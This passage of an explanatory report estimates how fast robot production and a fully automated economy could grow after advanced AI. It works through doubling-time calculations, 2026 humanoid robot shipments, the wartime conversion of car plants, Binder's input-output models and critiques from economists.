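They also expect it to run more slowly, partly because robots improve more slowly than AI. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of one to four years for robots. The range reflects two Goldman Sachs figures, an initial forecast that robot costs would fall by 15–20% a year and a later estimate of a 40% fall. At 40%, costs halve in 1.4 years, so robots may be improving as fast as chips.

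Copying a robot takes time. A company that has trained an AI model can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot would need years to make a million. Still, growth in physical industry may be harder to stop, even if it is slower. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. Industry can grow just by copying what it has, while software improves only through new ideas.

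### Ten times the output without robots

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold increase in the number of manual workers to get 12, then round down.

The estimate of how much better workers add comes from studies of mostly manual jobs. Someone three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 700 workers, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. This assumes that performance follows a bell curve. Another study cited in the note estimates that workers that far above the median produce 25 times as much as the median worker, measured in dollars, so a factor of two may be too low for some jobs. It's probably too high for an assembly line, where the speed of the line limits how much even the best worker can produce.

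Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Davidson and Hadshar use a figure below three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment. But good firms do well partly because they hire good workers, so multiplying the gain from better workers by the gain from better firms counts some of the improvement twice.

The extra manual workers would be people who had lost desk jobs to AI. If half of a country's workers had desk jobs and all of them switched, the number of manual workers would double. If a third had desk jobs, it would rise only 1.5-fold. The worldwide increase would fall well short of doubling, because manual workers far outnumber office workers and many office workers would retire rather than take manual jobs.

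The product is about 4 with the low values (1.6 × 1.7 × 1.5) and 14 with the high ones. Both figures assume that the extra workers have machines to use. If labour and equipment contribute equally to output, four times as much effective labour with the same equipment only doubles output, and the original twelvefold gain becomes sixfold. A sixfold gain would still be enormous, and people could use it to build the first robot factories, but output would jump only once rather than keep doubling.

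### How soon a robot could pay for itself

To estimate the speed of the next stage, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoid robots that can do every physical task as well as a person and cost what humanoids cost now. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and AI could make it twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. They take its price to be $100,000. Its payback time is then

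$100,000 / ($240,000 per year) = 0.42 years, or 5 months

(The note's summary table inverts this ratio.) Davidson and Hadshar treat the payback time as the doubling time. This is slightly cautious, since owners who continually reinvested their earnings in new robots could double the number of robots in about three and a half months.

However, the $100,000 covers only a small part of the factory's cost. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots have to cover a tenth of its cost. For the number of robots to double in one year, that year's robots have to cover the cost of a whole new factory, which is ten times as much. With a two-year doubling time, it is five times as much. Davidson and Hadshar consider two years long enough because a robot earns several times as much in two years as in five months. They write six times, but 24 months is 4.8 times five months.

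Two years is about right if the robot's entire price pays for factories and machinery. In reality some of it pays for wages and materials, which don't become more expensive in this way. If *k* is the share that pays for factories and machinery, the doubling time *T* in years satisfies

240 × *T* = 100 × [(1 − *k*) + 10*k*/*T*]

The left side is what a robot earns in that time, and the right side is what a new robot costs, both in thousands of dollars. The table gives the solutions.

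| Share of price for factories and machinery | Doubling time | Doubling time if AI halves all costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 months | 7 months |
| 30% | 15 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 19 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 17 months |

The last column reflects another of their suggestions, that half the cost of making a robot may be human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. This shortens the doubling time by about a third, rather than the half they assume, because faster doubling means that the cost of each robot has to include more of a factory.

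The equation leaves out the extra cost of building quickly. A new factory now takes one or two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks, about 50 times as fast. That seems too high, since a factory built in two months, 6 to 12 times as fast as now, would still have three months to make robots. Even this would be very expensive, if it were possible at all. They think the extra cost would be small with a two-year doubling time. Overall, they estimate a doubling time of one to two years without the savings from cheap thinking and about a year or less with them, which fits the middle rows of the table.

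Their other method, which they trust more, compares the value of factories with the value of their output. The note says US manufacturing produced $2.6 billion in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions, but the error doesn't affect the ratio. At that rate, manufacturing would take 2.1 years to produce as much as its own equipment is worth. AI management might raise productivity two- to fourfold, which would cut this to between six months and a year.

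That calculation treats labour as free, although labour makes up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If robots cost as much as the people they replaced, the 2.1 years would become 4.2, and the AI improvement would then cut that to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for the cost of robots. But steelworks, chemical plants and chip factories, which have the most expensive equipment, already run day and night, so they would gain the least.

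The note ends with two estimates of the doubling time, "about 1 year" for the imagined robots and "a few years" for real ones. The longer estimate seems safer for the first few doublings. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double.

The calculation ignores wear. If a robot pays for itself in one year but lasts only two, half of the new robots replace old ones, and the doubling time is twice as long. If it lasts only one year, the number of robots never grows.

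### Why the doubling could speed up

Manufacturers usually make a product more cheaply the more of it they have made. A **learning curve** describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time total production doubles:

cost = initial cost × 2^(−*n*/*d*)

Here *n* is the number of doublings so far and *d* is the number needed to halve the cost. A robot that costs half as much pays for itself in half the time, so every *d* doublings also double the growth rate.

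Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy figure for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest puts *d* at 1 but doesn't provide its data. Studies of other industries give 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is 3. Davidson and Hadshar settle on 1 to 5 for robots and exclude the figure for computer chips, which is 0.2 because of their rapid progress. The figures for chips and the whole economy measure research spending instead of units produced, so applying them to robots assumes that robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

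With a one-year doubling time and no learning, ten doublings take ten years. With learning, they take 5.8 years if *d* is 5, 4.4 years if it is 3, and only 2 years if it is 1. By then the doubling time would be three months, five weeks or nine hours, respectively.

A doubling time of nine hours shouldn't be taken seriously, because learning curves measure money, and halving the price of a robot doesn't make the concrete in its factory set twice as fast. The two authors also admit that a single part that stays expensive or slow to make, such as a precision gear, could hold back everything else. They still think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, partly because some animal populations already double that fast. Rat populations, their example for a fairly large and clever animal, double in about six weeks.

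### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, each shipped over 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI in the United States each shipped a few hundred or fewer. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

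Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates for the first half of the year ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure for China at over 40,000. Production is growing very fast whichever count is right. On Counterpoint's figures, it doubles about every six months, faster than in the calculation above. But people are building the robots, mostly with equipment that already existed, and production began from almost nothing.

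Prices aren't the main obstacle either. AgiBot took in almost $300 million and shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, although many were small models for shows. If a $31,000 robot could do $240,000 worth of work a year, it would pay for itself in about seven weeks.

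Most humanoids don't do that kind of work. Counterpoint Research found that in the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and 19% greeted or guided customers. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. IDC (2026) forecasts annual shipments of over 510,000 by 2030, which would still be very few compared with the number of factory workers worldwide.

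Humanoid robots already work in factories, but the work that suits them so far is mostly moving, sorting and inspecting things. AgiBot has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and another Chinese company, Galbot, has tested its robots on lines at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for its industrial model to 5,000. Shipment figures don't show how often the robots break down, who repairs them or how many hours they work, so we can't tell from those figures whether any of the robots have paid for themselves. AgiBot told Global Times that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype.

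Control has improved much more suddenly. In earlier tests by Anthropic, language models that directly controlled a robot arm's movements completed between 0 and 5.5% of full tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes how it controls exactly where a robot arm moves, which previously required a model trained on robot data. Astra briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models.

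The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects models to master the whole test soon.

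None of this is fast enough for a factory yet. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds to decide on a movement, while a BMW production line needs a new part every 37 seconds. Putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) found that Astra succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test of picking out objects, against 30% for conventional control software. But each attempt cost about $5, as much as an American manual worker costs for a quarter of an hour. The cost will probably fall, because models of a given ability keep getting much cheaper to run.

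Reliability may take longer. A robot that handles one part every 37 seconds handles about 2,300 a day. It would drop or misplace more than 100 parts a day with a 95% success rate, and would still fail about twice a day at 99.9%. Industrial robots achieve high reliability because engineers arrange everything around them so that the same movement always works. A general-purpose robot has to be nearly as reliable without that help.

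Williams found researchers divided about whether one large model could do both the reasoning and the movement. Chong Zhang at ETH Zurich thinks one eventually could. Zeyu Shen at Princeton objects that Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and far too large to run inside a robot. Large and specialised models may also work together. Huxiu reports that when Astra checked the movements proposed by a specialised model, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no further training.

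### Hands and touch

Some roboticists think that no amount of clever control will be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people's manual skill within decades. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also built humanoids since 1992.

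His argument is about touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

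Tesla and Figure AI planned to train their robots mostly on videos of people's hands, which contain no information about touch. Supporters of this approach point out that AI learned speech, images and language from huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in each case engineers already knew how to record the right signal and prepare it for learning. Speech recognition, for example, used methods that telephone companies had developed to preserve the parts of a voice that listeners need. Nobody has comparable methods for recording and replaying touch. He adds that no robot hand with jointed fingers is strong and durable enough for industrial work, so most robots still use simple grippers or suction cups.

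Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes a similar case about hardware. An average man can lift 20 kilograms in each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can hold only 9 and the well-known Shadow hand only 4. One robot hand is advertised as having 17 touch sensors, and another has 94. Better hands need new materials for skin and muscles, and someone has to test whether those materials survive a month of hard use. AI could reduce the number of designs that fail, but each test would still take a month.

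A reader of that article replied that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours. An AI that was better than people at nearly everything should be able to do the same, and existing robots could then do much more than they do now. XDOF's results support this reply, because better software doubled success on its test in two months. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has also changed his mind, and according to Huxiu he said his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough.

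Other results from this autumn support Brooks. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, but a person fitting a puzzle piece feels for the edge and adjusts the pressure.

Brooks's match experiment also suggests that touch may matter less than he thinks, because the woman with numb fingertips did light the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person but worked three times as many hours would do three quarters as much work, which could be worthwhile at $31,000. But the woman could still feel the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice, so a robot with no feeling in its fingertips would probably do no better than she did.

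Robots that build robots don't need to do everything people do. Engineers can redesign a robot so that grippers can assemble it, using parts that snap together and connectors that align themselves. Brooks himself describes how packaging and suction cups developed together until robots could easily pick up soft parcels. His case is strong against humanoids replacing nurses or electricians within a few years, but much weaker against a factory designed for robots. Miners and repair crews would still have to deal with places and faults that nobody designed.

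### How fast car plants switched to aircraft

Davidson and Hadshar expect manufacturers to convert existing factories to make the first large wave of robots. The best-known precedent is the American car industry's conversion in the Second World War.

The US government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942. General Motors had just combined five of its East Coast plants into a new division, Eastern Aircraft, to build two naval aircraft designed by Grumman. Grumman sent complete aircraft held together with temporary screws, so that the car engineers could take them apart and see how the parts fitted together. Eastern Aircraft's first Wildcat fighter flew at the end of August 1942, about seven months after the division was formed, and its first Avenger torpedo bomber followed in November. By the end of the war, the division had built about 7,500 Avengers and more than 5,000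 Wildcats.

Ford built a new factory instead, at Willow Run in Michigan, to make B-24 bombers. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and the first bomber made entirely there appeared in September 1942. The plant finished only a few dozen that year. It was short of workers, the Army kept changing the design, and Ford's steel dies were slow to alter. By the spring of 1944 it was producing more than 400 bombers a month. Ford took about a year and a half from the start of construction to build the first bomber, and about as long again to reach full speed.

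US production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944. That is four doublings in four years, the same pace that Davidson and Hadshar expect for early robots. Output tripled in 1941 but rose by only about 13% in 1944. The growth depended on human workers, who could learn a new job in weeks, and on designs that already worked.

AI could have avoided some of Ford's delays by testing the dies in simulation or planning the design changes better. It would have helped General Motors less, which copied finished aircraft and still took seven months to fly one. With a good robot design and wartime urgency, a converted car plant might therefore make its first robots in three to six months and reach high output in one to two years. These are guesses, but converting a plant within weeks seems unlikely given how long Ford and General Motors took.

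The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, at roughly 1.5 tonnes each, and a full-sized humanoid robot weighs about 70 kilograms. By weight alone, a tenth of the car industry could make 190 million robots a year. A tenth of that number is more realistic, because each robot needs dozens of precise motors and gearboxes, and the suppliers of those parts would have to expand too. Human workers could build all 19 million, which would be several hundred times this year's production.

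## How fast a fully automated economy could double

Converted car plants could build robots only if other firms sent them more steel, motors and electricity, and those firms would need more supplies too. Estimating how fast the whole system can grow therefore requires tracing these purchases through every industry. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this in 2026 with official US statistics and concluded that an economy run entirely by machines could double its physical output about once a year.

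### What every industry buys from every other

An **input-output table** lists how much each industry buys from each of the others in a year, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to closely track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Companion tables show what equipment and buildings each industry owns.

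The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Take an economy with a single product. Suppose that each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units as inputs, wears out 0.05 units of equipment, and needs 0.6 units of equipment in place. That leaves 0.45 units for new equipment:

growth rate = (1 − 0.5 − 0.05) / 0.6 = 0.75

This is a continuous growth rate of 75% a year, so the economy doubles in 0.69/0.75 years, or about 11 months. If people consumed half of the 0.45, doubling would take 22 months.

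This calculation doesn't include workers. In today's economy, extra machines would sit idle without people to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out things.

With many products, the calculation becomes a matrix equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of every industry's output. *A* contains the inputs each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it wears out, *B* the equipment it needs in place, and *g* is the growth rate. The solution gives the highest growth rate the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it. The mix matters because a country can't use extra steel without enough factories to turn it into machines.

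### About a year with today's methods

Part 1 of Binder's 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies this equation to the US tables for 2017, using 398 of their 402 industries. Binder replaces all workers with robots and computers but leaves production methods otherwise unchanged. The table gives his growth rates as months per doubling. Each row keeps the restrictions of the rows above it.

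| Restriction added | Current operating hours | Day-and-night staffing, as in wartime | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and drilling need twice the equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume 40–50% of the surplus | 36 | 26 | 15 |

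Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could repair machines faster than people do but some downtime is unavoidable. Less detailed tables for other rich countries give similar results.

He assumes that a robot costs $30,000, less than a third of the price Davidson and Hadshar used. For computing power, he uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. People work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, so one server could replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the data centre, the server costs $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker replaced. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, while construction's share rises from 5% to 20% and machinery's from 1% to 17%.

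Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude, so the true cost could be very different. Binder writes in his August essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly affect growth. But his own figures in Part 1 show that, with day-and-night staffing, such a rise would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, which is still fast but not a small effect. The low share of chips in total output also doesn't show how quickly anyone could build more chip factories.

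Construction delays slow this economy just as they would slow the spread of fusion plants, and they matter more when growth is faster. If new equipment in the one-product economy starts work after a delay of *t* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* × e^(*gt*) = 0.75

A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 15, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 23. Making the equipment twice as productive would reduce the 23 months only to 16. Binder allows an average delay of one month for equipment and six for buildings. A six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction, since some of the materials arrive near the end. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

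How much people would consume is harder to estimate, but Binder thinks competition would keep it low. If two countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvested only half, the other would have more than twice its output after two years.

### Metals and oil

A growing economy has to mine poorer ore. If ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to process twice as much rock per tonne of metal, and Binder assumes that it needs twice the equipment. Copper is his main concern. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about 800 million tonnes, as much as people have mined so far. The copper content of typical ore would fall from 0.5% to about 0.37%. In an economy ten times today's size, it would fall to 0.15%, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper.

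At concentrations below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Its atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Before ores became that poor, most electrical equipment could switch to aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable must be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Iron is also plentiful. Since mining is about 1% of total output, Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only 0.02 over the first several doublings.

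Gold is harder to supply because ordinary rock contains only about 4 grams of it per thousand tonnes. Getting today's yearly production of roughly 3,500 tonnes from such rock would mean processing almost 900 billion tonnes. At $130 a tonne, this would cost about as much as the whole world economy produces in a year. But most gold goes into jewellery, bars and coins. Electronics use only around 300 tonnes a year, and people already own more than 200,000 tonnes. Even if electronics use doubled every year without recycling, the existing gold would last about nine years. Copper can also replace gold in many connections.

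Dysprosium could cause more trouble, because it helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, and miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. This would make some motors more expensive without stopping production.

Oil would run short first. People have extracted almost 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling today's economy would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that growing it fivefold would use 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than remains. The economy would therefore have to run mostly on electricity after a doubling or two. With day-and-night staffing and expected 2030 prices, the doubling time is 17 months with nuclear power and 18 months with solar panels and four hours of battery storage.

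Those figures exclude construction delays, so the table's 14 months, which includes them, looks too optimistic. In that estimate, Binder accounts for the switch to electricity only by doubling the equipment used in mining and drilling. His figures for an electric economy suggest a doubling time closer to 20 months once delays are added, and four hours of batteries wouldn't last through a night.

### The first doubling takes longest

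The rates so far apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries. Compared with that mix, the United States has far too many shops and offices and far too few foundries. In Part 2 of the series, Binder simulates the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides what to build at each moment but can never let people consume less than they do now.

A simpler formula explains why the transition takes years but not decades. Suppose investors put a share *f* of today's output into a new automated sector, which grows at a rate *g* and needs equipment worth *k* years of its output. The new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

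time in years = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*f*)

Because *f* is inside a logarithm, it has little effect on the doubling time. Binder finds that the economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical investment, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

In the full simulation, machinery and metals double within months, since both industries are small today and resources can move into them easily. Electricity and other utilities take longer because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Every industry uses energy, so Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. With day-and-night operation and no delays, utilities double in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Converting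 existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most are homes or still in use.

The robot population passes 20 million after about four years, a number that converted car plants could plausibly supply. Investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders, so Binder expects prices to rise at first and thinks factories might hire more people. The four years begin only when machines can do every necessary job, which today's robots are far from doing.

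### Four to eight months with other methods

Engineers designed the factories of 2017 for expensive human workers and low interest rates. In Part 3, Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if producers chose their methods again, using only existing or past technology. He assumes that machines run day and night and that builders match the fastest construction times on record, with no wait for permits. This starting point gives a doubling time of 12 months.

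Factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs, and removing these shortens the doubling time to between nine and ten months. Better management would help a little, and cheaper, less durable equipment would help more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine does almost all of its work when its output is a tiny share of the economy. Cheap robot labour would also make it worthwhile to use more labour and less machinery. Together, these changes bring the doubling time to about six months.

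Binder then looks at old production methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Relying on more labour was a disadvantage when wages rose, but it becomes an advantage if robots are cheap. For 97 products comparable across time, he uses a program to choose the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He leaves out the separate shift towards labour because the old methods already capture it. With the other changes included, the shortest doubling time is between four and five months. Binder's central estimate is four to eight months.

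The saving from removing offices is easy to believe. The limits on how light and short-lived equipment could be are much less certain, because the AI model Claude estimated them without measurements. Someone would also have to relearn how to build machines that nobody has made for decades. Binder didn't recalculate the effects of poorer ores and scarce oil for these methods. If people consumed half the surplus, the doubling time of four to eight months would become eight to sixteen.

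### If people must still do some of the work

Many economists think a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed:

gain in output = [1 / (1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now applies to tasks instead of research inputs, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. If AI did all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%.

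That calculation leaves the former office workers idle. If they all moved into physical work and doubled its workforce, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%. Binder similarly argues in his August essay that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is more than four doublings, which leaves several years to automate the last tasks. The argument works for jobs that many people can learn quickly, but it is much weaker if only a few hundred specialists understand the remaining task.

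The historical record seems to support the economists. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed near 2% throughout. When Jones and Tonetti extend past patterns of automation into the future, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead improved as fast as the computer industry has, their equations would produce infinite income around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

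These forecasts depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks each industry had automated over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their estimate falls to 0.1 percentage points.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) adds that companies would direct research towards the weak links because removing them would be so profitable. Jones and Tonetti instead assume that new ideas help all tasks in a fixed pattern, and they leave out AI that improves itself. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner.

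Binder and the economists disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines can do every task, and Binder doesn't predict when that will happen. The history of computers is good evidence that partial automation produces slow growth, but we can't infer from it what full automation would do.

Physical tasks could be the last to be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that physical work needs 10 million times as much computing as cognitive work. In its numerical example, AI can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years, but all physical work only after 92. Computing power in the example grows by about 22% a year, far below the 2.5-fold growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported.

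It also contains a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second but then uses 10²² per year, which is about 30 million times less. Correcting this shortens the time to physical automation to about six years. But the example includes only half a million workers. With a billion, it would take about 44 years, or ten if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. Cognitive work may well be automated first, as Davidson and Hadshar also expect, but little evidence supports a gap of eight decades. The example also leaves out hands and touch sensors, which may limit robots more than computing does.

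### Regulation and slow adoption

New technologies often take decades to spread. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. AI workers might also spread faster than cars or railways did, because a firm could take them on much as it hires skilled staff.

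Regulation could have a larger effect, because a government could ban robot factories or refuse them land and power. Binder argues that production would then move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon be far richer and better armed. The formula for the transition partly supports him, since even a tiny initial investment catches up within about twelve years. But a small country would need to import chips and machine tools, and a few governments could block those sales. According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, the economy could double yearly even under heavy regulation. This is reasonable for rules about how factories operate, since American factories already followed many such rules in 2017, but it doesn't cover a ban.

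Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview in Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is fair, because input-output tables can show how much an economy could build but not what its owners or governments would allow.

### Samuel Hammond's case against the growth models

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that forecasts of explosive growth, which he defines as 30% a year or more, misuse economic theory. He mainly criticises a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises. The review finds that standard growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers.

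Hammond says this result follows almost automatically from one assumption. When machines replace labour, output depends only on capital, *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α

If α is exactly 1, doubling capital doubles output and growth continues forever. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite. Economists distrust models that depend on such an exact value.

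The criticism is correct about the distant future, but it matters much less for the first thousandfold increase. If α is 0.9 and owners reinvest a constant share of output, the growth rate falls by 7% each time capital doubles, so it halves after ten doublings. Binder also gives a physical reason for starting with α close to 1: a second factory identical to the first, with its own supplies, should make as much as the first. Returns would fall if land, ore or fuel ran short, and he estimates the effects of ore and fuel directly. Hammond also argues that new ideas are getting harder to find, but this doesn't affect the calculation, which assumes no new ideas.

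Binder's argument about demand is stronger. The objection is that if owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty cities. Binder answers that companies and governments competing for power would keep building anyway. This kind of demand can exist, since wartime governments bought nearly 100,000 aircraft that no consumer wanted in a single year. However, the fastest growth would then look more like an arms race than an ordinary boom, and owners who felt safe might choose to grow much more slowly.

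Hammond also doubts that today's institutions could survive such a pace. He compares explosive growth to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds, which would kill the driver. China's economy grew about 10% a year, but it was copying technology that richer countries already had. Planning disputes can last longer than several of Binder's doublings, so growth that fast would require new laws or owners who ignored the existing ones.

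### Why GDP might not show it

Binder measures growth in tonnes and kilowatt-hours, while most economists forecast GDP, and the two growth rates could differ enormously. The economist Phil Trammell explains in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP growth is the average growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose factory goods double every year while human services, such as nursing and live music, grow by 1%. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows by about 50% in the first year. As factory goods become cheap, people may spend only 5% of their money on them. GDP then grows by about 6%, even though factory output is still doubling.

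This is a form of **Baumol's cost disease**, the tendency of services that can't be made more productively to take up a growing share of spending. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but points out that a high price for babysitting doesn't slow steel production. Trammell adds that something similar could happen even after full automation, as spending might keep shifting from goods that have become almost free to new ones that are still hard to make. He still thinks GDP growth ten times today's rate is more likely than not within 50 years.

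Low GDP growth would therefore be poor evidence that nothing unusual was happening, especially if the concern is the number of drones or power stations. Trammell suggests a more direct signal, which also comes from input-output tables. Economists can trace each dollar of a product's price back through all its suppliers and add up how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If the workers' share reached zero, production could continue without people. For American semiconductors, workers receive about half, and that share has barely changed.

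### Yearly doubling compared with weeks

An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times as large after a decade. At today's growth rate of around 3%, that would take more than two centuries. Binder thinks that even with a slow start, everyone in the world could have the living standards of a wealthy American within "a decade or so" of full automation. This would require more than ten times today's physical output.

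Yet very little of this would happen in the first few weeks. In ten weeks, an economy that doubles every year grows by 14%. One that doubles every four months, the fastest end of Binder's central range, grows by 49%. An economy would need several years to build up its foundries, machine shops and power stations before it reached either rate.

For the one-product economy to double every month, its growth rate would have to rise from 0.75 to 8.3, so each unit of yearly output could require at most 0.054 units of equipment instead of 0.6. If new equipment also took a month to start working, the limit would be 0.027, which is 22 times less than 0.6. Borrowing the best methods from the past 70 years would fall far short of this, even on Binder's most generous assumptions. Machines would have to be far lighter for what they produce and ready to work within days of being made.

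## A solar power system designed to copy itself

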